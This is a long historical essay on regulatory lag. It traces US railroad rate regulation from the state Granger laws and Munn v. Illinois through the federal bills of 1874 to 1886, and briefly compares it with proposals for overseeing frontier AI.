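# Why new industries are regulated late: technical complexity, interest-group politics and constitutional limits in the cases of railroads and frontier AI

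## What late regulation means, and three explanations for it

New industries usually operate for years before a legislature writes rules for them. Writers on technology policy call this the pacing problem. The narrower term *regulatory lag* means the time between public recognition of a harm and an enforced law addressing it.

American railroads began running trains around 1830. The House of Representatives first passed a bill to regulate railroad rates in 1874, but the Senate did not pass it. The first federal act, the Interstate Commerce Act, came in 1887, and the commission it created had no real power over rates until a further act in 1906. Meanwhile, Congress had been aiding railroads. Haney (1910), in *A Congressional History of Railways in the United States*, estimates that Congress granted about 155 million acres of public land for railroad building, some 70 per cent of it between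 1862 and 1866, and judges that ideas of regulating railroads overtook ideas of aiding them only around 1870.

Historians still disagree about why a legislature so busy with railroads took so long to restrain them. Some blame ignorance of the industry, others the companies and other organised interests, and others a constitution that split power between the states and the nation. People give the same reasons for the slow arrival of rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a handful of companies build. Yet by February 2026 members of Congress had introduced more than 300 bills on AI and state legislators about 1,200, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026).

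### Which clock to use

How late the railroad law was depends on where one starts counting and where one stops.

We can measure the delay in regulating American railroads from their first use, about 1830, or from the first state law. On 14 June 1839, Rhode Island's legislature appointed the first state board of railroad commissioners and let it examine any railroad's dealings. One purpose, according to an excerpt in Blackwell's *The Act to Regulate Commerce and Supplemental Acts*, was to secure equal treatment for passengers and freight in proportion to distance.

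The first recognised harm is harder to date. Rhode Island's legislators were evidently concerned about unequal treatment in 1839, but they may have been guarding against a harm that few people had yet experienced. Haney finds the first clear movement in Congress for control of rates in 1868, when members introduced three resolutions on the subject. Complaints in the states were older, so 1868 is a cautious date for recognition at the national level. If a serious bill is one that passed at least one chamber, the first was the McCrary bill of 1874, which would have set up nine commissioners to draw up a schedule of maximum rates. The House approved it by 121 votes to 116.

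The delay in regulating an industry can be measured up to enactment, when a law passes, or up to effective enforcement, when officials can make companies obey it. Texas shows how long the gap between the two can be. The state passed its first railroad law in 1853, and its early railroad charters (the acts that created each company) already fixed maximum rates, as the Texas State Library and Archives Commission records. Yet *Early Texas Railroads* describes a considerable delay before any agency made the state's later rules effective. Proposals for a railroad commission date from 1876, but the railroads' financial backers fought them. The legislature created the office of State Engineer in 1883, but the engineer had no power to compel obedience.

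| Starting point | Railroad date | Years to enactment (1887) | Years to effective enforcement (1906) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | about 1830 | 57 | 76 |
| First state law | 1839 | 48 | 67 |
| First recognised harm (in Congress) | 1868 | 19 | 38 |
| First serious bill | 1874 | 13 | 32 |

Depending on the dates chosen, the federal law was 13 to 76 years late. Regulatory lag in the strict sense, from recognised harm to enforced law, was 38 years. The choice of dates also biases the argument. Counting from 1830 includes decades when most places wanted any railroad they could get, which makes lawmakers look inattentive. Counting from 1874 starts after a remedy had been worked out, and so leaves out the years when ignorance would have mattered most. Stopping at 1887 leaves out how courts and weak drafting affected the law afterwards. Any comparison with AI has to measure between the same kinds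 of events for both industries.

### Why railroad rates caused trouble

Most of a railroad's costs are fixed. Track, bridges, stations and interest on debt cost about the same whether ten trains run or a hundred, and one extra carload adds very little cost. Several railroads, and often barges or ships, competed for traffic between the big cities, while a typical farm town had only one railroad.

Suppose a railroad joins two cities and passes through one farm town halfway. Its fixed costs are $1,000 a day. Hauling one more carload costs an extra $10 from city to city, or $5 from the town to either city. Sixty carloads a day go the whole way, and competition from a rival line has cut the price of that trip to $15, so this through traffic contributes $300 a day to the fixed costs. The town's twenty carloads a day have to cover the other $700, so each pays $40 to go half the distance. This is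 long-and-short-haul discrimination, which means charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. Without the through traffic, the town would have to cover the whole $1,000 and each of its carloads would pay $55, so the town is better off with the through traffic even though the rates look unjust.

Arthur Twining Hadley, a future Yale professor, made this argument in 1885. Frank Taussig of Harvard reached a similar conclusion in 1891 by a different argument, that when many kinds of traffic share one set of costs, a railroad moves more freight overall if it charges each "what the traffic will bear." Giocoli (2015), in *When Law and Economics Was a Dangerous Subject*, recounts the debate and sides with Hadley and Taussig, but concedes that they failed to persuade most of their fellow economists. Lawmakers therefore had no single expert view to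 follow.

The arithmetic shows that some discrimination can help the town, but not that the company will charge only $40. The company could charge $50 and keep the difference, and the town would still be better off than with no through traffic. To tell whether the company is keeping such a difference, an outsider has to compare the railroad's total revenue with its total costs, and the company held those figures.

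Some real rates differed as sharply as those in the invented example. Haney reports that, according to a congressman in 1876, certain goods travelled from New York to San Francisco for $6.00, while railroads charged $8.29 to carry them to Winnemucca, Nevada, 400 miles short of San Francisco. Ships could carry goods to San Francisco but not to Winnemucca, which is inland in the desert.

Two other practices, pools and rebates, came from the same cost structure. Rival lines between big cities cut prices until none of them could pay its debts, because almost any rate above the small extra cost of a carload was worth taking. They responded by forming pools, agreements to share traffic or revenue in fixed proportions, which removed the reward for taking a competitor's freight. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) describes long-distance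 markets with explicit but only partly successful cartels and rates that swung widely, and local markets with prices at or near monopoly level. Rebates were secret refunds that gave favoured shippers a lower rate than the published one. Large shippers could demand them, and a railroad could use them to cheat on its pool undetected. According to the National Archives' summary, the 1887 act prohibited all three practices.

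Lawmakers could write railroad rates into law, let a commission set maximum rates, or ban particular practices, and they could leave enforcement to the courts or to a regulator (Poole and Rosenthal 1994, *Congress and Railroad Regulation*). Each choice helped different shippers and railroads.

### The knowledge explanation

The technical complexity explanation is that the law came late because lawmakers did not understand the technology or the industry well enough to write it. If that is right, a law should follow soon after a competent inquiry explains the problem. Legislatures with the same reports should act at about the same time, even if their local economies differ. Early bills should be cruder than the one that finally passes. A bill that sits for years and then passes with little change would count against the explanation.

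Lawmakers' claims of ignorance are weaker evidence. In 1872 the Senate asked a committee what power Congress had over railroad rates. The committee's majority declined to commit itself, saying that the subject was novel and that it lacked the information it needed. That may have been honest, but a senator who wanted to offend neither farmers nor railroads had reason to give the same answer.

The committee's plea also combined two problems. One is failure to understand, where the facts are available but nobody in the legislature can interpret them. Study, staff and expert witnesses can fix that. The other is the information gap, where only the regulated companies have the facts. In 1876 a House committee investigated an alleged deal between five leading railroads and a small group of oil men. According to an Iowa congressman whom Haney cites, nearly two months after the committee called for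 papers and witnesses, one witness had appeared and nobody had produced a document. Knowing more economics would not have helped the committee. It needed the power to compel witnesses and documents, which the companies had reason to resist, so an interest group can cause an information gap.

The gap matters for AI today. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that companies often have legal and commercial reasons to withhold information about risks. Its example is a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats, which many businesses joined but few used to share anything useful.

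The best-known theory of late regulation is the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that regulators know too little about a technology when it is new and have too little power to change it once it is established. David Collingridge, a British scholar, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology's social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology", as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time people can see the harm, businesses and customers depend on the technology and resist change. For railroads, the theory implies that ignorance should explain the lack of regulation in the early decades, and that organised interests should explain the delay in later ones.

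States did try to control railroads early, writing rates into charters before anyone knew what a railroad network would look like. These rules made it harder to adopt better ones later. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1819 that a corporate charter was a contract, so a state could not change the terms unless it had reserved the right to do so (Kanazawa and Noll, 1994, *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation*).

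*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, argues that experience since the 1970s has been better than Collingridge expected. Regulators handle new technologies fairly well when the dangers are familiar, as with a new factory that emits a known pollutant. They do worse when the danger works in an unfamiliar way, when it depends on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. There is a good case that frontier AI fits all three descriptions.

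### The interest explanation

The interest-group explanation is that the law came late, or took the form it did, because organised economic groups blocked, delayed or shaped it. Its strongest theoretical support comes from the economist George Stigler. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can want four things from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, rules that hamper substitutes, and help in fixing prices. It often gets them because the costs are spread thinly across everybody else. A voter who loses a few dollars a year to an import quota has no reason to study it, while the companies that gain will work to unseat a politician who opposes it.

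Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s, as trucks began taking freight from railroads. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railroads with short average hauls stood to lose the most business. Across 48 states, limits were stricter where rail hauls were shorter, and looser where more farms owned trucks and where roads were better. Together, these three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks. The road result could equally reflect legislatures acting in the public interest, since heavy trucks damage weak roads. The rail result is harder to explain that way, and so is the rule in Texas and Louisiana that halved a truck's permitted load if it served two or more railroad stations.

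Later writers call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. A reassessment in ProMarket says he "overclaims" with his "as a rule". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman. In this version, even rules that do some good, such as requiring proof that new drugs are safe, can favour large companies, because they can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

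If interest-group politics explains the railroad delay, the same bill should fail repeatedly even when nobody has raised a new factual question. States with the same information but different mixes of farmers, merchants and railroads should act at different times. The final law should contain something for each group whose support it needed. Stigler's theory adds that a law should arrive when a powerful part of the industry comes to want one. The theory also applies to delay, since he held that a well-organised opponent can weaken, postpone or stop a measure.

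The interest-group explanation can fit any outcome, because a late law can be attributed to industry opposition and a prompt one to industry support. To test it fairly, a researcher has to identify which companies would gain from a given rule and which would lose before looking at what they did. Railroads did not all have the same interests. A line serving many farm towns that had no other practical way to ship and a line that depended on traffic between cities could take opposite sides on the same rule.

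Poole and Rosenthal offer a different political account, the coalition explanation. They argue that a law passes only once its subject lines up with lasting party and regional divisions that can supply a stable majority. On this view, lobbying matters less than the makeup of the parties.

### The constitutional explanation

The constitutional explanation is that regulation comes late because the United States divides power between the states and the nation, and its courts can strike down or narrow what either one passes. If this is right, we should expect states to act first and lose in court, and Congress to act soon after a ruling settles who has the power. We should also expect debates to focus more on authority than on merits, and Congress to legislate earlier wherever nobody disputes its authority.

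Some early evidence supports this. The minority on that Senate committee opposed rate regulation as unconstitutional, and by Haney's account, most railroad lawyers around 1870 denied that the federal government had any power over railroad management. But Congress had already used its power over interstate commerce to regulate railroads twice, in an 1865 act that let connecting lines exchange traffic and an 1873 act on livestock shipments, so any real doubt was about its power over rates.

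Interest groups can also make constitutional arguments they do not believe. Haney thought that many opponents of regulation sincerely held views formed in an older political school, but that the railroads' financial allies made the same arguments. One way to tell the two apart is to see whether a company's argument changes when its interests do. A railroad that denies federal power before Congress and then invokes it in court to escape a state law is not opposing regulation out of constitutional conviction.

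### When waiting makes sense, and what AI oversight would cover

Late regulation is not necessarily a failure, though all three explanations treat it as one. Kanazawa and Noll point out that mid-nineteenth-century states had to consider whether controlling rates would stop companies from building new lines, a serious concern for counties that had no railroad yet. In Illinois, which they studied closely, regulation apparently did not slow investment, but voters in 1870 could not have known that it wouldn't. Brookings describes a modern form of this concern, that lawmakers in the middle of a technological change tend to define the future by what they know today.

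Whether it is wise to wait depends a good deal on whether the harm can be undone. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a common pattern in which rules lag behind an industry and then catch up, as they did with car exhaust. It calls this pattern a success only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. In the case of railroads, a company could refund an overcharge but could not restore a brakeman's lost hand.

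That difference also separates rate regulation from safety regulation. Rate regulation divides money among shippers, towns and investors, and no rate would seem correct to all of them. Safety regulation concerns whether a brake or a boiler will fail, and what it would cost engineers to prevent it. Buck explains in *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* (2025) that the United States still assigns the two to separate bodies, with the Surface Transportation Board handling railroad economics and the Federal Railroad Administration handling safety. A finding about why rate laws came late may therefore not apply to safety laws.

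Most proposals for overseeing frontier AI are closer to safety regulation than to economic regulation. They have three main parts. The first is testing, in which the developer, an outside body or a government office checks a model for dangerous abilities and failures before and after release. The second is incident reporting, which requires developers to tell an authority when a model causes serious harm or nearly does. CSIS suggests copying aviation, where airlines and manufacturers send reports to a research organisation that circulates them without names. The third is legal power to delay or withdraw a model that fails its tests. Brookings would put an economic rule ahead of these measures, requiring dominant companies to give others access to computing power and models on fair terms, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see. This duty resembles the economic regulation of railroads,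 but a law could give auditors access without giving it to competitors.

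## State railroad laws in the Midwest and Massachusetts, 1869-1877

Midwestern farmers were complaining about railroads by the late 1850s, and Kanazawa and Noll describe two changes in the next decade that left them worse off. Many charters of the 1850s set maximum rates, but the cost of hauling freight fell during the 1860s, so the limits became increasingly generous to the railroads. Competition still lowered rates between big cities, but a farm town with one railroad had only the limit to protect it. Beginning in 1863, Congress and the Supreme Court also moved most private lawsuits against railroads from state to federal courts. Farmers who used to sue over unjustified short-haul rates at the county courthouse now usually had to go to the state capital, where judges and juries were less sympathetic.

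Between 1869 and 1874, five states passed railroad laws. Massachusetts set up a commission to investigate railroads. Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin then passed laws limiting rates, which became known as the Granger laws after a farmers' organisation called the Grange.

### Advice, fixed rates and commission rates

Massachusetts created its railroad commission in 1869, and Charles Francis Adams Jr. headed it for many years. The commission could investigate a railroad and publish its findings, but it could not set rates. Adams doubted that legislators could set them sensibly, and wrote in 1871 that no general law could fit "a whole railroad system in all its manifold details". According to the historian Noam Maggor's *Escaping the Periphery* (2024), Adams concentrated on collecting information, making the companies' finances public and getting their voluntary cooperation. The commission,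 often described as weak, probably had more influence than its formal powers suggest, because the legislature kept the right to alter or repeal a railroad's charter and to revise its fares. A company that ignored the commissioners therefore risked a less patient response from the legislators.

Illinois had to change its constitution before it could regulate railroads more strictly. Opponents defeated railroad bills in the legislature throughout the 1860s, partly by arguing that a charter was a contract the state could not rewrite. In 1869 the legislature passed a weak law requiring reasonable and uniform rates, but Governor Palmer vetoed a stronger bill on constitutional grounds. The next year a convention drafted a new constitution, which declared railroads public highways and ordered the legislature to set "reasonable maximum rates". In an early attempt to close the information gap, the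 constitution also required each company to keep public records of its shareholders, assets and debts, and to report to the state every year under oath.

In 1871 the Illinois legislature passed its first railroad act under the new state constitution. The act put rigid limits on rates, and the Illinois Supreme Court struck it down in 1873. Voters soon voted out the chief justice, C. B. Lawrence, who later joined the lawyers arguing for the railroads and warehouses in Washington.

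Under a replacement act passed in 1873, a commission drew up a schedule of rates, and a court would presume that any higher rate was unreasonable unless the railroad could show otherwise. This put the burden of proof on the railroads, which had the cost figures and had to produce their accounts to justify charging more. According to Maggor, the commissioners could also inspect a railroad's books, compel witnesses and impose fines, and the attorney general had to pursue the cases they began.

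The other three states tried fixed rates too. Minnesota wrote limits into law in 1871, then created a board in 1874 to set maximum rates. Iowa's 1874 law capped charges per ton-mile (one ton moved one mile) and sorted railroads into three classes, with the lowest limits for the biggest companies. Wisconsin's 1874 Potter law, named after state senator Robert Potter, fixed rates for different classes of railroad. According to the Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*, the law also created a commission with power to strike down rates that were too high.

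| State and year | Who decided the rates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 1869 | The companies, with a commission to investigate and advise | Adams headed it for many years |
| Illinois, 1871 | The legislature | State supreme court struck it down in 1873 |
| Illinois, 1873 | A commission, subject to the courts | Lasted |
| Minnesota, 1871 | The legislature | Gave way to the 1874 law |
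| Minnesota, 1874 | A commission | Legislature removed the power over rates in 1875 |
| Iowa, 1874 | The legislature | Repealed in 1878 |
| Wisconsin, 1874 | The legislature, with a commission | Repealed in 1876 |

None of the laws that set rates directly lasted more than about four years. Rates set by commissions lasted longer in Illinois but not in Minnesota, where the legislature replaced the commission after a year with a single commissioner who could only examine the companies' books and report to the governor.

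### Did the Potter law ruin Wisconsin's railroads?

The Potter law became the standard example in warnings against writing rates into statutes. Railroad presidents told the governor that it would cut their rates by 25 to 30 per cent. Hadley, the defender of cheap through rates, wrote in 1885 that in the law's second year no Wisconsin railroad paid a dividend and only four paid interest on their bonds. He also wrote that construction had stopped and that the men who had passed the law hurriedly repealed it. Other writers copied this account for years.

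*The Effects of the Granger Acts* (Charles Detrick, 1903) used figures that the railroads had supplied to *Poor's Manual*, an investors' yearbook. It compared the four Granger states with Indiana, Michigan, Nebraska and Missouri, which were similar in size, population and railroad mileage but had no comparable laws. During 1874 and 1875, track mileage grew by 6 per cent in the Granger states and 4.1 per cent in the others. Wisconsin's grew by 8.7 per cent, the fastest of the eight. Average net earnings in those two years were 29 per cent above their 1871-72 level in the Granger states and 15 per cent above it in the others, though Detrick warned against relying heavily on that comparison because the earnings data were thin.

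Hadley was therefore wrong that construction stopped. The slump he described was largely national and followed the financial panic of 1873. But the figures do not show that the Potter rates were harmless, because some of the new track must have been started before the law passed and it is unclear how far the railroads charged these rates. The president of the Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul told the governor that his directors would disregard them, and William Larrabee, a later governor of Iowa, wrote that companies in the Granger states never complied with the letter of the laws. The Milwaukee company's average receipts per ton-mile fell by 16 per cent between 1873 and 1875, much less than its president had predicted, and that average includes traffic outside Wisconsin.

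The better argument against statutory rates is that they were hard to set, correct and enforce. Loading and unloading a car costs the same however far it travels, so a uniform charge per mile will be too low for short trips or too high for long ones. A legislature that got a rate wrong could correct it only by passing another law. The charter limits of the 1850s had become too high because they did not fall with costs. When a company refused to comply, someone had to sue to enforce the rate.

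Charles Perkins, a manager of the Burlington railroad, thought it absurd that a body of mostly lawyers and farmers should decide such questions. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Adams, who had no railroad to protect, was nearly as harsh. Adams thought the problem called for patient study, and that the Granger legislatures had gone at it "like so many bulls at red rags".

Iowa's legislators had an alternative to fixed rates in the Tufts bill, which would have left the final say on rates to the courts, as in Illinois. The railroads supported the bill, and George Miller reports in *Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad Company v. Iowa* that the radicals dismissed it as a "railway measure". The legislators chose fixed rates partly because they expected the companies to do well before judges and commissioners, and the companies expected the same. The railroads mounted their full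 constitutional attack only on the laws with rigid rates, and left alone the Illinois act of 1873 and the Minnesota act of 1874. Boden (1971), reviewing Miller's later book *Railroads and the Granger Laws*, calls the Illinois type of law a limited victory for the railroads.

### Farmers, merchants and manufacturers

Historians long gave the Grange most of the credit for the state railroad laws. The standard study, by Solon Buck in 1913, treated the farmers' movement and the campaign for railroad regulation as separate in origin but joined in one crusade. The timing fits this account, since Iowa had 806 local granges per 100,000 farming people in September 1874, a few months after its law passed, and 382 by July 1876, when support for such laws was fading across the region.

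Other evidence fits less well with the view that the Grange drove these laws. The historian Mildred Throne points out that the Grange's constitution forbade it to take political action. In Iowa, its leaders backed the Tufts bill alongside the railroads, and the Burlington railroad's lobbyist wrote privately that the Grange leaders were indignant when the stricter law passed. The name "Granger laws" came largely from opponents, who described the laws in the eastern press as a farmers' assault on property.

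Miller found that merchants in the Mississippi River towns were the main force behind Iowa's railroad law. Iowa grain sold at a world price, so a buyer could offer a farmer that price less the cost of getting the grain to market. Suppose the railroad charged 12 cents a bushel to carry grain to the river town of Burlington and 10 cents to carry it past Burlington to Chicago. All else being equal, a Chicago buyer could offer the farmer two cents more, and the river merchant would lose the trade. Iowa's law set its ton-per-mile limits at roughly the level of the Chicago rates, which was what the river merchants needed.

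Miller's evidence, drawn from the railroad's own letters and the course of the bills through the legislature, is good on who stood to gain but weaker on why the law passed when it did. David Crosson, in a review of *Railroads and the Granger Laws*, objects that the river towns had been sponsoring such laws since 1860 and got one only when rural districts began to support it in 1874. Miller does not adequately explain that shift, or the shift back before the repeal. In Wisconsin the support was broader. Evelyn Atkinson, in *Popular Sovereignty and Railroad Regulation*, found farmers, merchants, townspeople, passengers and lawyers all trying to bring railroads under public control.

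For Illinois, Kanazawa and Noll had better evidence than letters, because voters there decided on the railroad article of the 1870 constitution in a separate ballot. They compared the results in 101 counties, leaving out Chicago's, with each county's farming, coal production, party loyalties and access to railroads and rivers. The article won at least two-thirds of the vote in every county. Every kind of community should have opposed it if voters had expected regulation to help railroads fix prices, as Stigler's theory would suggest. Predicted support rose from 77 per cent where farms grew the least grain to 92 per cent where they grew the most. It was about eight points lower in counties with a Mississippi port, which had another way to ship. This is some evidence against the idea that river merchants led the movement everywhere, although county totals cannot show how merchants voted.

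The delegates who drafted the article were less united than the voters. On one motion to strike out the requirement to set maximum rates, about a quarter of them sided with the railroads, against the wishes of large majorities in their districts. A delegate's vote depended heavily on whether his district already had railroads. In the model, an otherwise typical Republican had a 21 per cent chance of voting for rate limits if his district had no railroads, and an 86 per cent chance if it had average service. These percentages are rough because the sample is only 66 votes, but the gap is large. Delegates from places still waiting for a line had the most reason to fear that regulation would stop new construction.

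Maggor argues that rate control was industrial policy, and that the accounts above concentrate too much on who paid what. On this reading, western states wanted cheap local transport so that they could build their own factories instead of shipping raw materials east. They had precedents from the canal age. In 1841 Ohio charged two to four times as much to carry New York salt on its canals as to carry Ohio salt. Phenomenal World's *Developmental Tracks* (2025), a shorter version of Maggor's argument, quotes testimony to a Senate committee in 1886, in which an Iowa farmer said the railroads' policy seemed to be "to keep us producers of raw material". A machinist from Des Moines complained that eastern manufacturers could send goods into Iowa more cheaply than Iowans could ship them within the state.

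This explains why people who did not farm cared about rates, and it fits Miller's finding that the Iowa law was meant to keep trade in the state. It is weaker evidence of what legislators intended in 1874, because the witnesses spoke twelve years later. Midwestern manufacturing grew from about 125,000 jobs in 1860 to more than 1.1 million in 1900, but the region's population, coal and farm markets were also growing, and Maggor does not separate their effects from those of the rate laws.

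### Munn v. Illinois

While legislatures were repealing some of these laws, the railroads were challenging them in court. The leading case concerned grain elevators. Grain from a large part of the Midwest had to pass through Chicago's elevators, and nine firms there jointly fixed the price of storage, according to the University of Groningen's *Supreme Court Case*. An Illinois act of 1871 capped their charges. Munn, who owned an elevator, argued that the cap deprived him of property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids.

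In *Munn v. Illinois*, decided on 1 March 1877, the Supreme Court upheld Illinois's price limits on grain elevators by seven votes to two. It upheld the states' railroad laws the same day. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on an old principle of English law. Owners whose use of their property affects the whole community give the public an interest in that use, and must accept public control for as long as it continues. Ferries and mills had long been subject to price limits on this ground, and Waite held that the same principle covered elevators that controlled the grain trade. According to the summary at the head of the official report, a statutory price limit on such a business "establishes no new principle in the law". Waite admitted that legislatures could abuse the power, but held that the remedy was elections, not the courts.

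Justice Stephen Field, joined by Justice William Strong, called this "subversive of the rights of private property". Field argued that property is valuable because of the income it brings, so a law that cuts the income takes part of the property. Miller shows that this was the newer idea. In the 1850s and 1860s, liquor dealers had challenged state bans on selling alcohol, and most courts ruled against them, reasoning that the dealers still owned their liquor and had no right to a profit on it. American courts had also recognised the states' power to control railroad prices since at least 1831. But a majority of the Court adopted Field's view of property before the end of the century.

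The Court allowed a state to regulate a business carried on entirely within its borders, even if the rules indirectly affected interstate commerce, at least until Congress acted. This power mattered a great deal because most Iowa and Illinois grain was shipped out of state. The Court withdrew much of it in 1886 in *Wabash v. Illinois*.

### Why the states could act before Congress

State legislatures had passed railroad rate laws by 1874, thirteen years before Congress, although they had little staff and no settled body of railroad economics to draw on. That rules out the simple explanation that regulation came late because legislators lacked knowledge. Detrick's comparison states provide further evidence against it, since legislators in Indiana and Missouri could read the same reports and newspapers as those in Illinois and Iowa but passed no comparable laws.

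Legislators' ignorance helps explain the quality of the early laws. Illinois moved from rigid limits to a reviewable schedule within two years, and Minnesota replaced a fixed tariff with a board in three, roughly as one would expect of legislators learning from experience. But a court ruling forced the change in Illinois, and Iowa chose the cruder design even though the better one was under consideration.

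The constitutional explanation accounts for about four years of delay in Illinois, between the veto of 1869 and the act of 1873. It does not account for the repeals, since Minnesota and Wisconsin gave up their laws before the Supreme Court ruled, and Iowa repealed its law after the state had won. The companies also may not have fully believed their own constitutional case. In a memorandum of December 1875, Perkins wrote of the states' power to regulate the rates of railroads whose charters did not protect them, "This power we have never heard denied." Yet lawyers for the Chicago & North Western, who had prepared their case in close collaboration with the lawyers for Perkins's railroad, told the Supreme Court that no such power had ever been conceded.

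Organised interests explain more than technical complexity or constitutional limits, though they mainly explain how the laws were shaped and ended. The railroad companies won over a quarter of the Illinois delegates against the wishes of the delegates' own voters, refused to charge the rates they disliked and supported the commissions they found acceptable. Their opponents' majorities were often temporary. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Potter Law (1874)* records that the coalition elected in 1873, which passed the law, combined Grangers, Democrats and the liquor trade. These groups seem to have had little to hold them together for long, and the law lasted two years.

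## How the Interstate Commerce Act was delayed and passed, 1874-1887

In 1874, while Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin were passing railroad laws, the House of Representatives approved a federal one, the McCrary bill. Under the bill, commissioners would have set maximum rates and could have demanded witnesses, books and documents. A company that charged too much would have faced a fine of $500 to $5,000 for each offence, plus damages. Haney notes that a ban on unjust discrimination appeared only in section 15, almost as an afterthought, because most supporters of regulation at the time wanted lower rates more than equal ones.

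Opponents argued that Congress could not hand its powers to commissioners, and that the railroads would corrupt the commissioners anyway. Supporters answered that the states would never agree on uniform rules and that farmers could not rely on the courts. The shipper with the right to sue was often a middleman, who had no reason to seek redress for the farmer who had borne the loss. The bill passed the House by five votes but made no progress in the Senate.

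### The Windom report, 1874

The Senate had set up its own inquiry in December 1872, a select committee on transport routes to the seaboard under William Windom of Minnesota. It reported in April 1874 in two volumes of more than 1,400 pages. The committee concluded that Congress had the power to regulate interstate railroads, but thought that fixing rates on 1,300 railways needed more detailed information than it or Congress had.

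Under the committee's smaller proposals, companies would have to publish their interstate rates and give notice before raising them. No railroad could charge more for a trip to or from a river or lake port than for a longer trip on the same line. A new Bureau of Commerce would collect a yearly report under oath from every interstate railroad on its rates, rebates, receipts, spending and stock. But the committee relied on competition to make transport cheap. This would come from better waterways and from one or more freight railroads that the government would own or control, since private lines always ended up combining.

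The committee was right that the government lacked the figures, but the McCrary bill required its commissioners to investigate before setting any rates and let them demand the companies' books. A senator whose only objection was missing information could have voted for it. The Senate lacked a majority willing to press for direct regulation, and its committee had recommended something else.

### Pennsylvania oil and the Hopkins bill, 1876

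In 1876 James Hopkins, a Pittsburgh congressman, introduced a bill whose main provision outlawed rebates. Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a history hostile to regulation, describes him as acting for a group of independent oil producers in western Pennsylvania. In a speech that Haney summarises, Hopkins openly tied the bill to the oil business, telling the House that Pittsburgh had once had sixty refineries and now had barely a third as many, of which only half had made money. Hundreds of citizens and the city's Chamber of Commerce had petitioned for help.

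Hopkins blamed secret deals between the railroads and rival refiners. Early in 1872 the oil producers had learned that their freight rates would double. A congressional investigation then found that the railroads serving the oil region had agreed with a firm called the South Improvement Company to control the oil trade and share the profits. The railroads had to cancel the contracts, and the company lost its charter. In August 1876 James Wilson of Iowa read the House part of one contract, in which the railroad promised to raise or lower its rates as far as "necessary to overcome such competition", so a refiner outside the deal could lose his business even if he was as efficient as anyone.

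The House was investigating a similar alleged deal that summer, but the railroads were not producing their papers. When the committee called more witnesses, only the treasurer of Standard Oil of Cleveland came. He admitted that his company had a practical monopoly but would say nothing to incriminate the railroads. Wilson complained that a railroad director whom witnesses had linked to the deal was sitting in with the committee, and that railroad presidents and directors held seats in the House.

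The missing facts mattered, because nobody could prove a secret rebate without the contracts. But the facts were missing partly because the committee's members would not insist on having them and did not protest when witnesses ignored the committee.

### Reagan's bill, 1877-1885

John Reagan of Texas, who chaired the House commerce committee, introduced his first railroad regulation bill in 1877. The next year his committee rewrote a Pennsylvania member's bill, partly to add a ban on pools, and the House passed the rewritten bill on 11 December 1878 by 139 votes to 104.

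Reagan's bill of 1878 set no rates. He thought that a law fixing them could not be fair to either the railroads or the public, and he complained that even his supporters kept misunderstanding this. His bill prohibited particular practices on interstate shipments of a carload or more:

- Companies could not give rebates or charge two shippers different rates for the same service.
- Competing railroads could not pool their freight or earnings.
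- No railroad could charge more per carload for a shorter haul than for a longer one, with no exceptions.
- Every depot handling freight had to post its rates in large type, and companies had to give five days' notice of any change.

An injured shipper could sue in federal court for three times his loss. A company would owe the government at least $1,000 for each offence, half of which would go to the informer. Courts could compel railroad officials to testify and produce their books, though prosecutors could not use that evidence against the witness. Informers and compelled testimony were a sensible answer to secret rebates, which shippers could not discover from posted rates.

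The Senate's commerce committee took no action on the bill. Reagan introduced it again in 1879 and 1880. In January 1880 Albert Fink, in *Argument Before the Committee of Commerce*, told Reagan's committee that nobody could do justice to a subject "so complicated" in a short space. Fink knew the business as well as anyone in the country, but he also managed the pool of the main eastern railroads, which the bill would have made illegal.

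Reagan then had trouble getting the House to consider the bill at all. According to the roll calls collected in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1993), 73 per cent of members voting in March 1881 refused to take it up. In June 1882 supporters tried to bring a bill to the floor by a motion that needed two-thirds, and the motion failed when the House divided 61 per cent to 39. Reagan already had a worked-out text and had carried the House once, but too few members would give the subject time.

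Reagan got House time for his bill in December 1884 and offered it in place of the commerce committee's bill, which had no long-and-short-haul rule. Between 16 December and 8 January the House took 22 recorded votes on the legislation, several of them about the treatment of Black passengers, including one on "separate but equal" accommodation. On 8 January 1885 the House rejected a railroad commission by 126 votes to 96 and passed Reagan's bill by 161 to 75.

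Within weeks the Senate replaced the whole text with a bill by Shelby Cullom of Illinois, which it passed by 43 votes to 12. Cullom's main provision was the commission that the House had just rejected. Both chambers now had large majorities for regulating railroads but could not agree on how. Although petitions were arriving from citizens and boards of trade across the country, the session ended without a law.

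### The Cullom committee, 1885-1886

In March 1885 the Senate appointed a Select Committee on Interstate Commerce, made up of five senators under Cullom, to investigate during the summer recess. It could summon witnesses but could hire only a clerk and a stenographer. It had no experts, and its members admitted they could not collect the technical information and statistics the subject deserved. They held hearings in the main commercial cities and sent questions to state railroad commissioners, boards of trade, farmers' organisations and railroad managers. The committee reported on 18 January 1886.

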